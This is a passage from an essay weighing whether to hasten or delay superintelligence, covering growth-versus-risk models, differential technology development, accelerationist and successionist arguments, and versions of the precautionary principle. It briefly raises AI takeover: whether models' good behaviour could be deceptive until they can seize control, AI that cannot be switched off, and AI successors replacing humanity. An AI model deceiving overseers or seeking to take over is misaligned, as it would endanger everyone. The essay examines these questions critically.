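Even if speed adds danger, faster growth might be worth some of it. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction. He finds that people should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, because ten is the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. He estimates that a year of life is now worth about six times annual consumption for the average American.

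If γ is 1, the value of life rises slowly as people get richer, and Americans should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the value of life rises quickly, and they should stop after four and a half years, with a 4 per cent risk. If the AI is twice as dangerous, the ratio is five and they should stop at once whether γ is 1 or 2. But with γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should carry on for a while, because they value a year of life at only two and a half times their consumption.

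In Jones's second model, people take a single risk of extinction when they adopt the AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Same growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption at once | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of only 7 per cent, because each further increase in consumption adds so little that wellbeing approaches a ceiling. On a scale where death is 0 and the average American's life is 6, the ceiling is 7. Without AI, ordinary growth would still take people part of the way there, making that future worth an average of 6.5. A gamble on reaching 7 is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least 6.5 ÷ 7, or 92.9 per cent.

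The model puts no such ceiling on longer life. Halving the death rate from 1 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, which is why lower mortality changes the results in the table so much. People who think AI will mainly make them richer should therefore be much more cautious than people who think it will cure diseases.

Jones also found that giving more weight to the future can make people *less* cautious. With γ at 2, discounting the future very little lowers the highest acceptable risk for unlimited consumption from 7 per cent to 3 if AI doesn't affect mortality, but raises it from 30 per cent to 91 if AI halves the death rate. The second result seems to conflict with Bostrom's finding that anyone who counts future generations should put safety first, but Jones's second model compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. Never adopting it would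 deny longer lives to every later generation, while a delay would not. Jones says it may be best to wait as long as waiting can reduce the risk.

People can also pay for safety directly. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, notes that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, or $5,000 a year for twenty years. In most of his scenarios the best policy is to spend at least 1 per cent of national income on reducing the risk. The effect of that spending depends on how much danger safety research removes, which Gan could only guess.

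### AI before nanotechnology

People could try to change which technologies come first, rather than the speed of progress as a whole. One early proposal was to build AI before molecular nanotechnology, machines that could assemble products atom by atom and perhaps copy themselves. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky recalls a debate from around 1997 or 1998 over whether people could defend themselves against such machines. Others trusted walls of diamond-like material. He replied that diamond doesn't withstand a nuclear weapon, and that attackers had held the advantage over defenders since 1945.

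Yudkowsky realised during the debate that humanity could die out. He concluded that AI had to come first and that work on it should go ahead at full speed. That was already his plan, and he later criticised himself for finding a new reason for it instead of reconsidering it.

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom favoured getting superintelligence before nanotechnology. He argued that superintelligence could help people build defences against nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. He added that people would eventually have to face the dangers of superintelligence anyway.

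Suppose nanotechnology carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction, which superintelligence would eliminate if it came first, and superintelligence carries a 20 per cent risk if nobody rushes. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity's chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent. If superintelligence comes first, it is 80 per cent. But if developers have to rush to build superintelligence first, and rushing raises its risk above 28 per cent, humanity's chance of survival is lower than if nanotechnology had come first.

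By the early 2020s nobody had built the machines Yudkowsky feared, so a project rushed to meet his 2010 deadline would have taken on extra risk to escape a danger that wasn't close. Anyone who now wants to hurry because of another threat should have good evidence about when it will arrive.

### Protective technologies first

Bostrom's 2002 paper also introduced differential technological development, the principle of developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. In biology, for example, he wanted more work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and protective equipment, and he wanted to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

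Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed this into a principle for governments and research funders in a 2022 paper, *Differential Technology Development*. They distinguish technologies that make a dangerous technology safer, such as a reactor that shuts itself down when it overheats; technologies that defend people against its effects, such as a vaccine against an engineered virus; and substitutes that do the same job with less risk, such as solar power in place of coal. Governments have already applied the principle to clean energy by subsidising it while taxing or restricting fossil fuels. Sandbrink and colleagues acknowledge that the principle works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and influence when it arrives, but they think both are sometimes possible.

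Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a version called "d/acc" in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The "d" stands mainly for "defensive", but also for "decentralised" and "democratic". He wants faster progress in physical protection, defence against disease, computer security and ways of checking information. He prefers tools that people can use without relying on a central authority, because a government powerful enough to suppress every dangerous technology would also be dangerous.

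These proposals avoid much of the conflict between speed and safety. Better air filters help protect a city from both natural and engineered diseases without delaying cancer drugs. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes a similar point about public funding, where favouring safety would mean redirecting effort from speeding up science, without slowing it down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue for general progress but agree that speeding up vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering viruses may do more good than changing the pace of all research.

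### Telling protection from danger

Air filters are easy to classify as protective, because they protect people even if their enemies have them too. Research on viruses is harder to classify. If a laboratory makes a virus more contagious in order to prepare a vaccine, the plans for that virus might help an attacker long before the vaccine reaches the public. Funders therefore have to judge each project rather than assume that everything labelled pandemic defence is protective.

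The same research often makes AI both safer and more capable. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train an AI system using people's judgments about which of two behaviours was better. They saw this partly as a way to make AI pursue what people want. The method later helped turn language models into useful chatbots, which attracted customers and investment and probably brought more powerful AI closer.

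Safety research that also speeds up capabilities can still be worth doing. If ordinary research reduces the risk from superintelligence by a tenth each year, a method that brings superintelligence forward by a year has to cut the risk by about a tenth to make up for the lost year. A method that halves the risk is well worth the lost year, but one that only makes today's chatbots more polite may not be. Nobody knows these numbers for most real methods, but the comparison shows that a project can't be judged only by whether it helps capabilities or is called safety research.

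Progress in capability can also help safety research. Gan cites Amodei's argument that present models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If so, some of that progress has offset part of the danger it created. This favours using existing models for safety work, but it justifies building stronger ones early only if the extra productivity outweighs the extra risk.

The overlap between safety and capability research makes rules hard to enforce. The AI Futures Project has suggested requiring companies to use at least 25 per cent of their computing power for published safety research. Gan notes that outsiders can detect large computing centres and can tell training a model from serving customers, but have more trouble telling safety research from capability research. A company could therefore relabel some of its ordinary work as safety research. Requiring publication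 would make this easier to spot, but would also give rivals any results that improve capability.

Buterin's January 2025 update, *d/acc: one year later*, includes a fallback that doesn't depend on such labels. He would first make users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. If that weren't enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical time, using controls built into industrial-scale hardware. This would allow more time for protective work in other fields, but it would also slow the AI safety research that needs the same computers.

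## What do today's accelerationists argue?

Accelerationists argue that we morally ought to speed up technological progress, especially in AI, so they would reject Buterin's idea of cutting the world's computing power for a year or two. Their reasons vary widely. Some want AI to save people who are now dying. Others trust markets more than governments, think that physics favours the growth of intelligence, or would welcome machines that replace humans. These reasons can conflict. For example, someone who wants AI to cure her father's cancer has no obvious reason to welcome machines that would replace humans.

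### The deaths that delay allows

In October 2023 Marc Andreessen, the American co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths that AI would have prevented, and that these deaths are "a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023). A second Fortune article asked about the lives AI might end, and whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI in medicine.

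Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, makes the humanitarian case more carefully in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett 2026). He expects faster AI to bring billions of living people better medicine, more wealth and more kinds of products, and he thinks people should weigh these benefits against the risk of extinction. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point.

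A simple count of deaths supports both judgments. In a population of 8.2 billion, ten percentage points of extinction risk equal 820 million expected deaths, while about 62 million people die from all causes in a year of waiting. One percentage point equals 82 million expected deaths, while some 620 million people die in ten years. (Barnett puts the ten-year figure at nearly a billion, which is too high at present death rates.) On this count, a delay saves lives if it cuts the risk by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point per year. If AI could prevent only half of all deaths, the threshold would be half as high.

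Barnett favours speed because he thinks the risk is very low and delay would hardly reduce it. His principle alone doesn't support speed, and in comments on LessWrong he acknowledges that his case depends in large part on the risk being low.

*The standard case for delaying AI* (Barnett 2025) suggests that speed is the practical choice for living people who put the risk of extinction below about 15 per cent, and that delay makes sense for those who think extinction very likely, say above 50 per cent. But the size of the risk matters less than how much people can reduce it. If a launch carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction and a year's work would halve it, waiting that year would save 410 million expected lives and lose at most 62 million.

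One reader of the 2026 essay suggested speeding up scientific tools such as AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing the development of chatbots. Barnett replied that medicine depends on the whole economy. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, because the scanners also depended on other industries, including large plants for liquefying helium. He expects general-purpose AI agents to do far more for health than specialised tools, and thinks the same qualities make these agents both useful and dangerous.

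That is a good reason to doubt that people could have all the medical benefits without the risk, but it also weakens the case for haste. If cures depend on factories, clinical trials and trained staff, getting the AI a year earlier may bring the cures forward by only a few months.

### Is failing to hasten a cure like killing?

A scientist who retires a year before she would have found a cure doesn't kill the patients who die that year. Any duty she had to keep working was a duty to help them, and most people think duties to help are weaker than the duty not to kill. Barnett, however, objects to the use of force. He compares a government that makes companies pause to a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating, and distinguishes both from someone who merely declines to contribute to medicine.

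Philosophers have argued about similar cases, in which someone takes away another person's protection from an existing danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a man who leaps from a burning building. His enemy removes the net a firefighter has put below him, and seems to have killed him without touching him. In another case, a client learns that her accountant has misunderstood her and is about to give a tenth of her income to save people in a poor village. She phones to stop him, and seems only to have let the villagers die.

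The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that withdrawing aid counts as merely allowing harm only if the person who withdraws it also provided it, and if the aid either needs more from that person or isn't yet working. On this view, a company that holds back its own unfinished AI at most allows deaths. A government that bans other people's research would find it harder to claim that it merely allows deaths, because it didn't provide the aid. Matthew Hanser puts such acts in a separate category, preventing people from being saved. He considers this worse than merely allowing harm when the resources the victims need don't belong to the person who interferes.

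Barnett is therefore right that a government needs a better justification for forcing a pause than for declining to fund research, but it may have one. Regulators who insist on trials for a new drug keep it from some patients it would have saved, and we don't call them murderers, because the drug might have killed others. The surgeon in Barnett's comparison endangers only the patient, so a closer comparison would be a surgeon whose equipment might kill everyone in the hospital.

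The distinction between killing and letting die can also favour caution. If it matters morally, deaths from AI should weigh more heavily than deaths from disease, because a developer whose superintelligence wipes out humanity has killed people, while supporters of a pause have at most prevented others from saving the sick. If the distinction doesn't matter, the two kinds of death weigh the same and only their numbers count. Calling delay murder therefore doesn't remove the need to estimate the risk from AI.

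### Learning by experiment

Andreessen also argues that free markets are the best way to organise a technological economy. He describes the market as a discovery machine that explores and adapts, according to ChainCatcher's *a16z founder issues a declaration of technological optimism*. Many companies try different things, customers abandon the failures, and other companies copy what works, whereas a planner would have to know in advance which ideas were good.

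The founders of effective accelerationism, a movement that began online in 2022, add several criticisms of central control in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022). They argue that officials rely on simple models of a society too complex to predict, that information deteriorates as it passes up a hierarchy, and that a corrupt person at the top can damage everything below. They also argue that control tends to reduce variety. In support of variety, they cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members differ in fitness.

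Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning (in which machines learn by trial and reward), shares this distrust. In a talk that NUS News reported in *Experience beats knowledge*, he said that calls for central control of AI come from fear, and that a central authority might become authoritarian or slow everything down.

Barnett applies the argument to safety. He writes that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed the problems in later versions. He thinks a halt would mostly interrupt this learning. He also favours a "presumption of liberty", partly because he sees no reason to think Britain should have industrialised more cautiously.

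This is strong evidence about most technologies. Fortune noted that Andreessen passes over centuries of market crashes, but if anything the crashes support him, because economies recovered. People can learn from an error if enough of them survive it. When an aeroplane crashes, engineers can examine the wreckage and change the design. Fisher's theorem likewise describes a population in which the less fit leave fewer descendants while others flourish. If one company's superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

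A market would not necessarily discourage such a company either. Competition works well when the people who take a risk bear the losses from their mistakes. Here, the owners receive the profits if a launch succeeds, but if it causes extinction, nobody is left to sue them and they lose no more than everyone else does.

Applying the lessons learned from using a technology can also require halting its use. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft in March 2019, and American regulators kept it grounded for about twenty months while Boeing changed the design.

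There is also a limit to how fast people can learn this way. Suppose a typical fault takes a year of use to notice. Developers who release a new generation every two years can correct the fault before the next release, but those who release one every three months will have three more generations in use before anyone notices it. One commenter on Barnett's essay similarly argued that people adapt more easily to gradual change than to very quick change. The argument from experience therefore supports putting AI into use, but at a pace that lets people respond to what they find.

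Barnett points to evidence that the process works for AI: language models have become better at doing what users want and at following safety guidelines. He sees no empirical evidence that their good behaviour is deceptive. Häggström, however, thinks current systems already show signs of the awareness that deception would require. Even if a weak system behaves honestly, that is limited evidence about how a powerful one would behave, because a system that couldn't seize control has little reason to try.

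### An appeal to physics

Effective accelerationism, usually written "e/acc", takes part of its name from effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible, and it opposes the effective altruists who want to slow AI. "Beff Jezos" is the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, as Lonsdale reveals in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*. Verdon is a theoretical physicist who led work on quantum deep learning at Google X before starting the computing company Extropic. The argument in his notes with bayeslord runs roughly as follows:

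1. Matter tends to reorganise itself so that it captures more usable energy and turns it into waste heat. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
2. Living things do this well because they make copies of themselves, which consume still more energy. Intelligence helps them find new supplies.
3. Capitalism does the same for a whole civilisation by moving resources to the organisations that use them best. The notes credit Nick Land, a British philosopher, with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence.
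4. The universe therefore favours futures with larger and smarter civilisations.
5. People should follow this "will of the universe" and help it along.

Even if the first four steps are true, the fifth doesn't follow, because they describe what tends to happen and the fifth is about what people should do. A reader of Beff Jezos and bayeslord imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her nutrients to return to the soil. The doctor might be right about the ecology, but that wouldn't be a reason to let her die.

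According to a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum's *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, supporters of e/acc tend to argue that fighting the universe is pointless because people will lose. But if the outcome is certain, no one needs to help bring it about. If people can prevent or delay it, they need a moral reason for deciding whether to do so.

A physical tendency also doesn't determine when something will happen. Graphite is a more stable form of carbon than diamond at ordinary pressures, yet diamonds last for billions of years. Even if physics did favour vast civilisations of machines, they might arrive in 2030 or in 2300.

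A high rate of energy use isn't obviously valuable. A forest fire releases energy much faster than the animals it kills. Verdon and bayeslord could reply that a civilisation that spreads to the stars will capture far more energy in the long run. But then they seem to value the civilisation and the minds in it, and their argument doesn't need the physics. Someone who wants intelligence to flourish for billions of years has the same reason as Bostrom to put survival before speed, unless it doesn't matter whose intelligence survives.

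Verdon and bayeslord have no particular allegiance to biological life, and they expect intelligence to need other bodies if it is to spread through space. They aren't worried that the new minds might be "zombies", intelligent but without experiences, because they think conscious minds would have an evolutionary advantage. They give no evidence for this, and our own brains do some useful things very well without consciousness, such as regulating balance and breathing.

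### Should we welcome our successors?

Earlier writers had already described the replacement of humanity as something to welcome. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), expected machines to outgrow us as children outgrow their parents, and thought we could regard them as our heirs. In the late 1990s, Yudkowsky was willing to defer to a superintelligence on whether people should survive.

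Richard Sutton thinks that AI, or people enhanced by AI, will inevitably succeed today's humans. He gave four reasons in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025): no government or organisation controls the whole world, researchers will eventually understand how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Sutton sees this succession as one of the great stages in the history of the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and life. He thinks people can largely choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring or as strangers.

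Patel accepted the four reasons but pointed out that succession could go well or badly. We would be alarmed to learn that the next generation of *humans* would be Nazis, so kinship isn't enough to reassure us. A Russian who was unhappy with the tsar still had reason to ask what kind of revolution was coming. Patel thought people should give AIs good values, as parents try to do with their children without planning their whole lives. Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone can agree on. Patel thought not, but said people can still teach their children to be honest. Sutton then suggested that any change should be voluntary.

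The philosopher Derek Shiller offers a more explicit argument that replacement would be good. The steps in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller 2017) are roughly these:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, love and an appreciation of beauty.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out the ageing, cruelty and self-defeating desires that evolution gave us.
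3. If people can greatly improve the lives of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if different individuals will exist as a result.
4. The land, energy and effort that support human beings could support artificial ones with much better lives.
5. Humanity could die out gradually and in comfort, so the cost to living people would be fairly low.
6. Once all this is possible, people should bring about human extinction and leave the resources to the artificial beings.

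Shiller defends the third step with a comparison to climate change. Most people think it would be wrong to cause severe warming for a small benefit to ourselves, even though the people who suffered would owe their existence to that choice. If it is wrong to make the future much worse for a small benefit, he sees no good reason to deny that we must make it much better when that takes only a small sacrifice.

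He rules out force and suicide, and suggests instead that each generation could be smaller than the last, with the final humans having their artificial descendants for company. He leaves open whether replacement is a duty, since people may have a right to have children. He concludes only that it would be the "good and decent thing" for the species to do.

Shiller argues that improving human beings instead would probably be harder than building new minds, because human bodies and brains were not designed for repair, and that even perfected humans would need a great deal of food and space. If imperfection makes life richer, designers could give artificial beings the right amount of it. If variety matters, designers could make beings that differ far more than humans do, and keep a few small communities of humans as well.

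The argument is valuable because it shows how much someone must accept to favour replacement. Shiller points out that a reader who finds the conclusion absurd can treat that as a reason to reject one of the assumptions.

The most obvious objection to giving way to machines is that they might not be conscious. Shiller assumes that people can build conscious machines, but calls it "very reasonable" to doubt whether we could ever know that we had. If a machine experiences nothing, nothing is good or bad for it, and a galaxy full of such machines might be worth no more than an empty one. The British cosmologist Martin Rees makes consciousness the condition for giving way, as the title of his interview with Daniel Faggella, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, suggests.

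Barnett thinks the objection that AI successors might not be conscious wrongly assumes that biological tissue has some special quality that computers can't reproduce. He may be right that tissue has no such quality, but the objection holds even if we are only unsure whether a particular design is conscious, because nobody can bring humanity back after discovering that its successors feel nothing.

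Others think people may prefer their own descendants even to better beings. Nina Panickssery, in *Why I am not a successionist*, contrasts our evolution from apes with a story in which chimpanzees farm llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The chimpanzees could reasonably object to this even if the llamas had better lives. Shiller would attribute their attachment to bias, and compares attachment to our own species with favouring our own race or sex. But racial discrimination harms existing people, whereas declining to create a happier machine harms nobody. A couple who want their own child do no wrong by turning down an unrelated embryo that would have had a happier life.

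### If AI replaces us, is the future lost?

Barnett uses the prospect of successors differently, to answer Bostrom's argument for safety. An asteroid that wiped out complex life would leave nobody to settle the stars, whereas an AI that killed humanity could build its own civilisation. Barnett therefore sees extinction by AI as a disaster for the eight billion people alive today but not for the long-term future. He argues that those who treat it as the loss of everything valuable usually do so because of an unstated preference for the human species.

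Critics in the essay's comments replied that AIs probably won't care about what humans care about, so a universe under their control would be worse by human standards. Barnett asked whose standards those were, since people disagree among themselves, and suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" to see how arbitrary the preference looks. He thought an AI civilisation might be far better or far worse than ours, and that people should suspend judgment until they have evidence. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* criticises Barnett and his colleagues for treating future AIs as morally worthy simply because they have goals, since even a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would qualify.

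The calculation from *Astronomical Waste* shows how much Barnett has to assume. Let *R* be the value of an AI civilisation as a share of the value of the human one it replaced. A takeover then loses only 1 − *R* of the future. If people wait *d* years out of a future of *T* years, the delay is worthwhile provided it cuts the chance of a takeover by more than

(*d*/*T*) ÷ (1 − *R*).

With a future of a billion years, a ten-year delay and an *R* of one half, the threshold is one part in 50 million. Even if the AI civilisation were worth 99 per cent as much as ours, the threshold would be only one part in a million. Barnett's reply therefore succeeds on the impersonal view only if he expects the successors to be, on average, at least as valuable as we are, or very nearly so, and suspending judgment doesn't justify that expectation.

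He also replies that a delay must change the distant future permanently, rather than postpone a transition to AI that will happen anyway. He says nobody would believe a forecast over such a long period about housing policy or war. The challenge is fair, because later events might wipe out whatever safety researchers achieve. But if there is even a 1 per cent chance that better initial values would last, the threshold with *R* at one half is still only one part in 500,000. Anyone who, like Thorstad, distrusts calculations that rely on a billion-year future will give this argument less weight.

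Living people have moral claims, however valuable their successors might be. In his LessWrong comments, Barnett objects to AIs taking power by violence, but he thinks it would probably be good, or at least neutral, if people willingly transferred power to them through legal and economic processes. Shiller's argument applies only if replacement requires comparatively little sacrifice from living people. Neither can therefore use the value of successors to justify a launch that might kill everyone.

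### What a fifty-year delay would cost

If superintelligence arrives fifty years later than it could have and is no safer for the delay, about three billion people will die in the meantime at present death rates, many of whom it might have saved. The humanitarian argument therefore supports developing it sooner, as long as extra time does little to reduce the danger.

The case for markets differs from the other arguments because it concerns who should decide how fast technology develops. A company that chose to spend fifty years on testing would not violate anyone's economic freedom, and competitors might copy it if customers preferred safer products. Andreessen and Barnett can use the case for markets against a compulsory pause, but it doesn't show that a free market would develop technology at the right speed or that governments should subsidise faster development.

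People who want intelligence to grow, or better minds to succeed us, would lose something by waiting fifty years, but only about one part in 20 million of the future if it lasts a billion years. That loss is a reason to hurry only if all else is equal, and it probably isn't, because fifty years of research might show whether machines are conscious and how to give them good lives. Shiller's plan already takes generations. One participant in a LessWrong discussion, *Alignment and succession*, imagines people who have come to know a particular AI well, admire its wisdom and compassion, and choose it as their descendant instead of having children. They could hardly do this with an AI that its developers had just switched on.

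Faggella, an AI market researcher, builds this concern into his idea of a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that people would want it to take over from them. In his interview series, he asks guests, including Sutton (*Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*), how to define and create such a being. Anyone who would accept only a worthy successor has to oppose a launch date that leaves too little time to check whether an AI is worthy. Sutton's four reasons don't favour an early date either, since an inevitable succession would still happen if people took longer to prepare for it.

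## When does uncertainty justify holding back?

Most of the calculations so far depend on the probability that superintelligence would kill everyone, and nobody has a reliable estimate of it. Supporters of precaution offer rules for deciding without one. The precautionary principle is a family of such rules, which share the idea that uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay guarding against it. The rules differ greatly in what they demand, and some lesser-known versions are easier to defend than the best-known ones.

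### Hans Jonas and the worse forecast

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979, English translation 1984), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas defended one of the most demanding rules for acting under uncertainty. He held that when humanity's existence is at stake, people should give a forecast of disaster more weight than a forecast of bliss. He reached this conclusion by arguing that the promise of modern technology had turned into a threat inseparable from the technology itself (Berdinesen, 2023). Earlier moral thinkers could concentrate on neighbours and contemporaries because few actions had effects much further away. Modern technology affects the whole planet and people not yet born, and our power to change the world has grown faster than our ability to foresee the results.

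He had several reasons. A large undertaking can go wrong in many ways and right in only a few. Evolution's mistakes were tolerable because its steps were small, whereas technology's steps are big. Technological change also gathers momentum, so people who choose to start it may not be free to refuse the next step.

Jonas also thought that a statesman might risk a nation's existence to save it from destruction, but that nobody may risk humanity's existence to improve a life that is already bearable. His reason was that people can live without the highest good but not with the greatest evil. His rule therefore forbids launching a superintelligence for the sake of abundance if there is a real chance that it would kill everyone, but might permit a launch that offered the only escape from some other catastrophe. Yudkowsky's early plan to build AI before nanotechnology could destroy humanity had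 the kind of rationale this exception requires, although the nanotechnology he feared did not arrive.

A cancer patient may not agree that life is bearable without the technology. Jonas was less troubled by this objection than most people would be, because he doubted that we should want to abolish death. A world where nobody died would have little room for children, and he valued the new perspective each generation brings. His answer won't satisfy readers who want a cure for ageing. The rule also sets no minimum probability, so taken literally, it lets a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction stop a project as surely as a one-in-ten chance.

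### The Rio and Wingspread wordings

Writers often connect the precautionary principle with Jonas, and Bertrand (2019) examines the link in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*. The version that governments adopted at the 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro is much milder. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Marine and Coastal Biodiversity* reproduces, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as their reason for postponing cost-effective protection. They can still decide that a measure costs too much.

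In January 1998 the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) brought together scientists, campaigners and others at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin, where they wrote a stronger version of the precautionary principle. According to SEHN's *Wingspread Statement*, the participants believed that existing rules, especially those based on risk assessment, had failed to protect health and the environment. IATP's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) covers any activity that "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, whether or not the harm is serious. It calls for precautions even before anyone has fully established cause and effect. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity and lists "no action" among the alternatives to consider.

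Under a rule like Rio's, an AI company couldn't refuse to pay for cheap safety tests on the grounds that nobody had proved its system dangerous. The Wingspread rule would require the company to show that the system was safe before launching it. Many people who want superintelligence soon could accept a rule like Rio's, but nobody yet knows how to meet the Wingspread requirement.

### Delay has victims too

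The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), objected that a strong precautionary principle forbids the delay it recommends. If a regulator holds back a new heart drug until its maker has proved it safe, some patients who could have lived will die. Waiting therefore also threatens health, so the principle rules out both waiting and approving the drug. Sunstein thought that people overlook this because they consider only some of the risks. They fear losses more than they regret missed gains, and they tend to assume that nature is benign.

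*The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) cites a related objection from the Dutch philosopher Henk van den Belt. He compared strong precaution to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies living as if God exists. But Odin might exist too, and might punish people for worshipping God. Someone who acts on mere possibilities therefore has as much reason not to worship God as to worship him. Similarly, a superintelligence might kill everyone, but so might an engineered plague that a superintelligence could have stopped.

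These objections defeat any rule that treats all threats alike. They are weaker against a rule that compares the threats, because the harms on the two sides are seldom equally large or equally likely. At present death rates, a year without superintelligence would mean at most about 62 million deaths, less than 1 per cent of the people now alive, and humanity would survive. Anyone who thinks an engineered plague is as likely to cause extinction as a hasty launch needs to give reasons.

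### A rule for catastrophes only

Sunstein favoured a narrower rule for catastrophes. When regulators face a possible catastrophe and can't put probabilities on the outcomes, he thought they might reasonably choose the option with the least bad worst case (an approach called maximin), as long as they also considered what they would give up by doing so.

In a 2006 paper on what he called the core precautionary principle, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner took his conditions for maximin from John Rawls. People must lack reliable probabilities and care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have possible outcomes that they can't accept. Gardiner added that the feared outcomes must be realistic.

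Superintelligence seems to meet some of these conditions. Informed people put the risk of extinction anywhere from almost nothing to near certainty, and hardly anyone finds extinction acceptable. But many living people care strongly about the gains, since they could hope for centuries of healthy life. For someone who counts future generations, a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny part of what a longer and richer future could bring, so a pause may pass Gardiner's test. A permanent ban probably doesn't, because it would lose nearly all the gains.

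The cautious option must also have a tolerable worst case. A pause does not have one if nuclear war or an engineered disease could kill everyone before the pause ends. People who think this could happen have to compare probabilities after all, however rough their estimates.

### Waiting in order to learn

Another argument for holding back does not depend on a special rule for disasters. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a decision is irreversible and better information is coming, waiting has a value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can miss. Economists call this option value, because someone who waits keeps the option of deciding either way.

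Suppose a new technology is 90 per cent likely to be safe. If it is safe, it will bring benefits worth 10 units in each of two periods. If it is unsafe, using it will cause a permanent loss of 100 units. People can launch now, never launch, or spend the first period on a test that shows for certain whether the technology is safe.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Launch now | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8 |
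| Never launch | 0 |
| Test first, then launch only if safe | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |

Testing first is better than launching now, because it gives up 9 units of expected benefit in the first period but avoids an expected loss of 10. Someone who compared only the first two choices would launch now.

Waiting loses its advantage if the test isn't good enough. If the test catches a share *d* of unsafe technologies and never rejects a safe one, waiting avoids an expected loss of 10 × *d*, which is more than the 9 units of expected benefit it gives up only if *d* is above 90 per cent. The case for waiting also depends on the loss being permanent. If people could withdraw an unsafe technology after one period, having lost only 10 units, launching now would be worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 17, almost twice as much as waiting, so they would do better to learn by using it.

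Deaths during the wait are permanent too, and the example includes preventing them among the benefits that waiting gives up. But people who wait can still choose to launch later, and that option matters because they may be unable to switch off a superintelligence once they have launched it.

Opponents of a technology can abuse option value. Wesseler and Zilberman show that the sooner people expect new information, the more weight its prospect gives to a possible harm. Opponents therefore gain most by raising a new worry just before the decision. If they keep doing this, a government can keep waiting for an answer that is always about to come. A pause for learning needs a stated question and a way to tell when researchers have answered it.

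### The proactionary principle

Max More, the philosopher who led the Extropians' institute, proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 to replace the precautionary one. He argued that people's freedom to innovate is highly valuable, even critical, to humanity. In his view, anyone who wants to restrict a technology therefore bears the burden of proof, and should rely on science rather than popular fears, count the benefits that would be lost, and keep the restriction in proportion to the likely harm.

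He is right to demand that people count forgone benefits, and doing so repairs the fault Sunstein found. It is harder to defend where he puts the burden of proof. When nobody can prove much either way, Wingspread's rule stops every project and More's allows every project, whatever is at stake. Courts can presume defendants innocent because we have decided that convicting the innocent is worse than freeing the guilty. To justify a similar presumption about technology, More would have to show that stopping a good technology is usually worse than allowing a bad one. That may be true of kitchen appliances, but it is hard to believe of a technology that might kill everyone.

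More also wanted people to give irreversible harms priority over temporary ones, which would favour a pause on superintelligence. But he gave immediate and well-established threats priority over distant and uncertain ones, which counts against one. So his principle doesn't settle whether to hasten superintelligence.

### What slow drug approval cost

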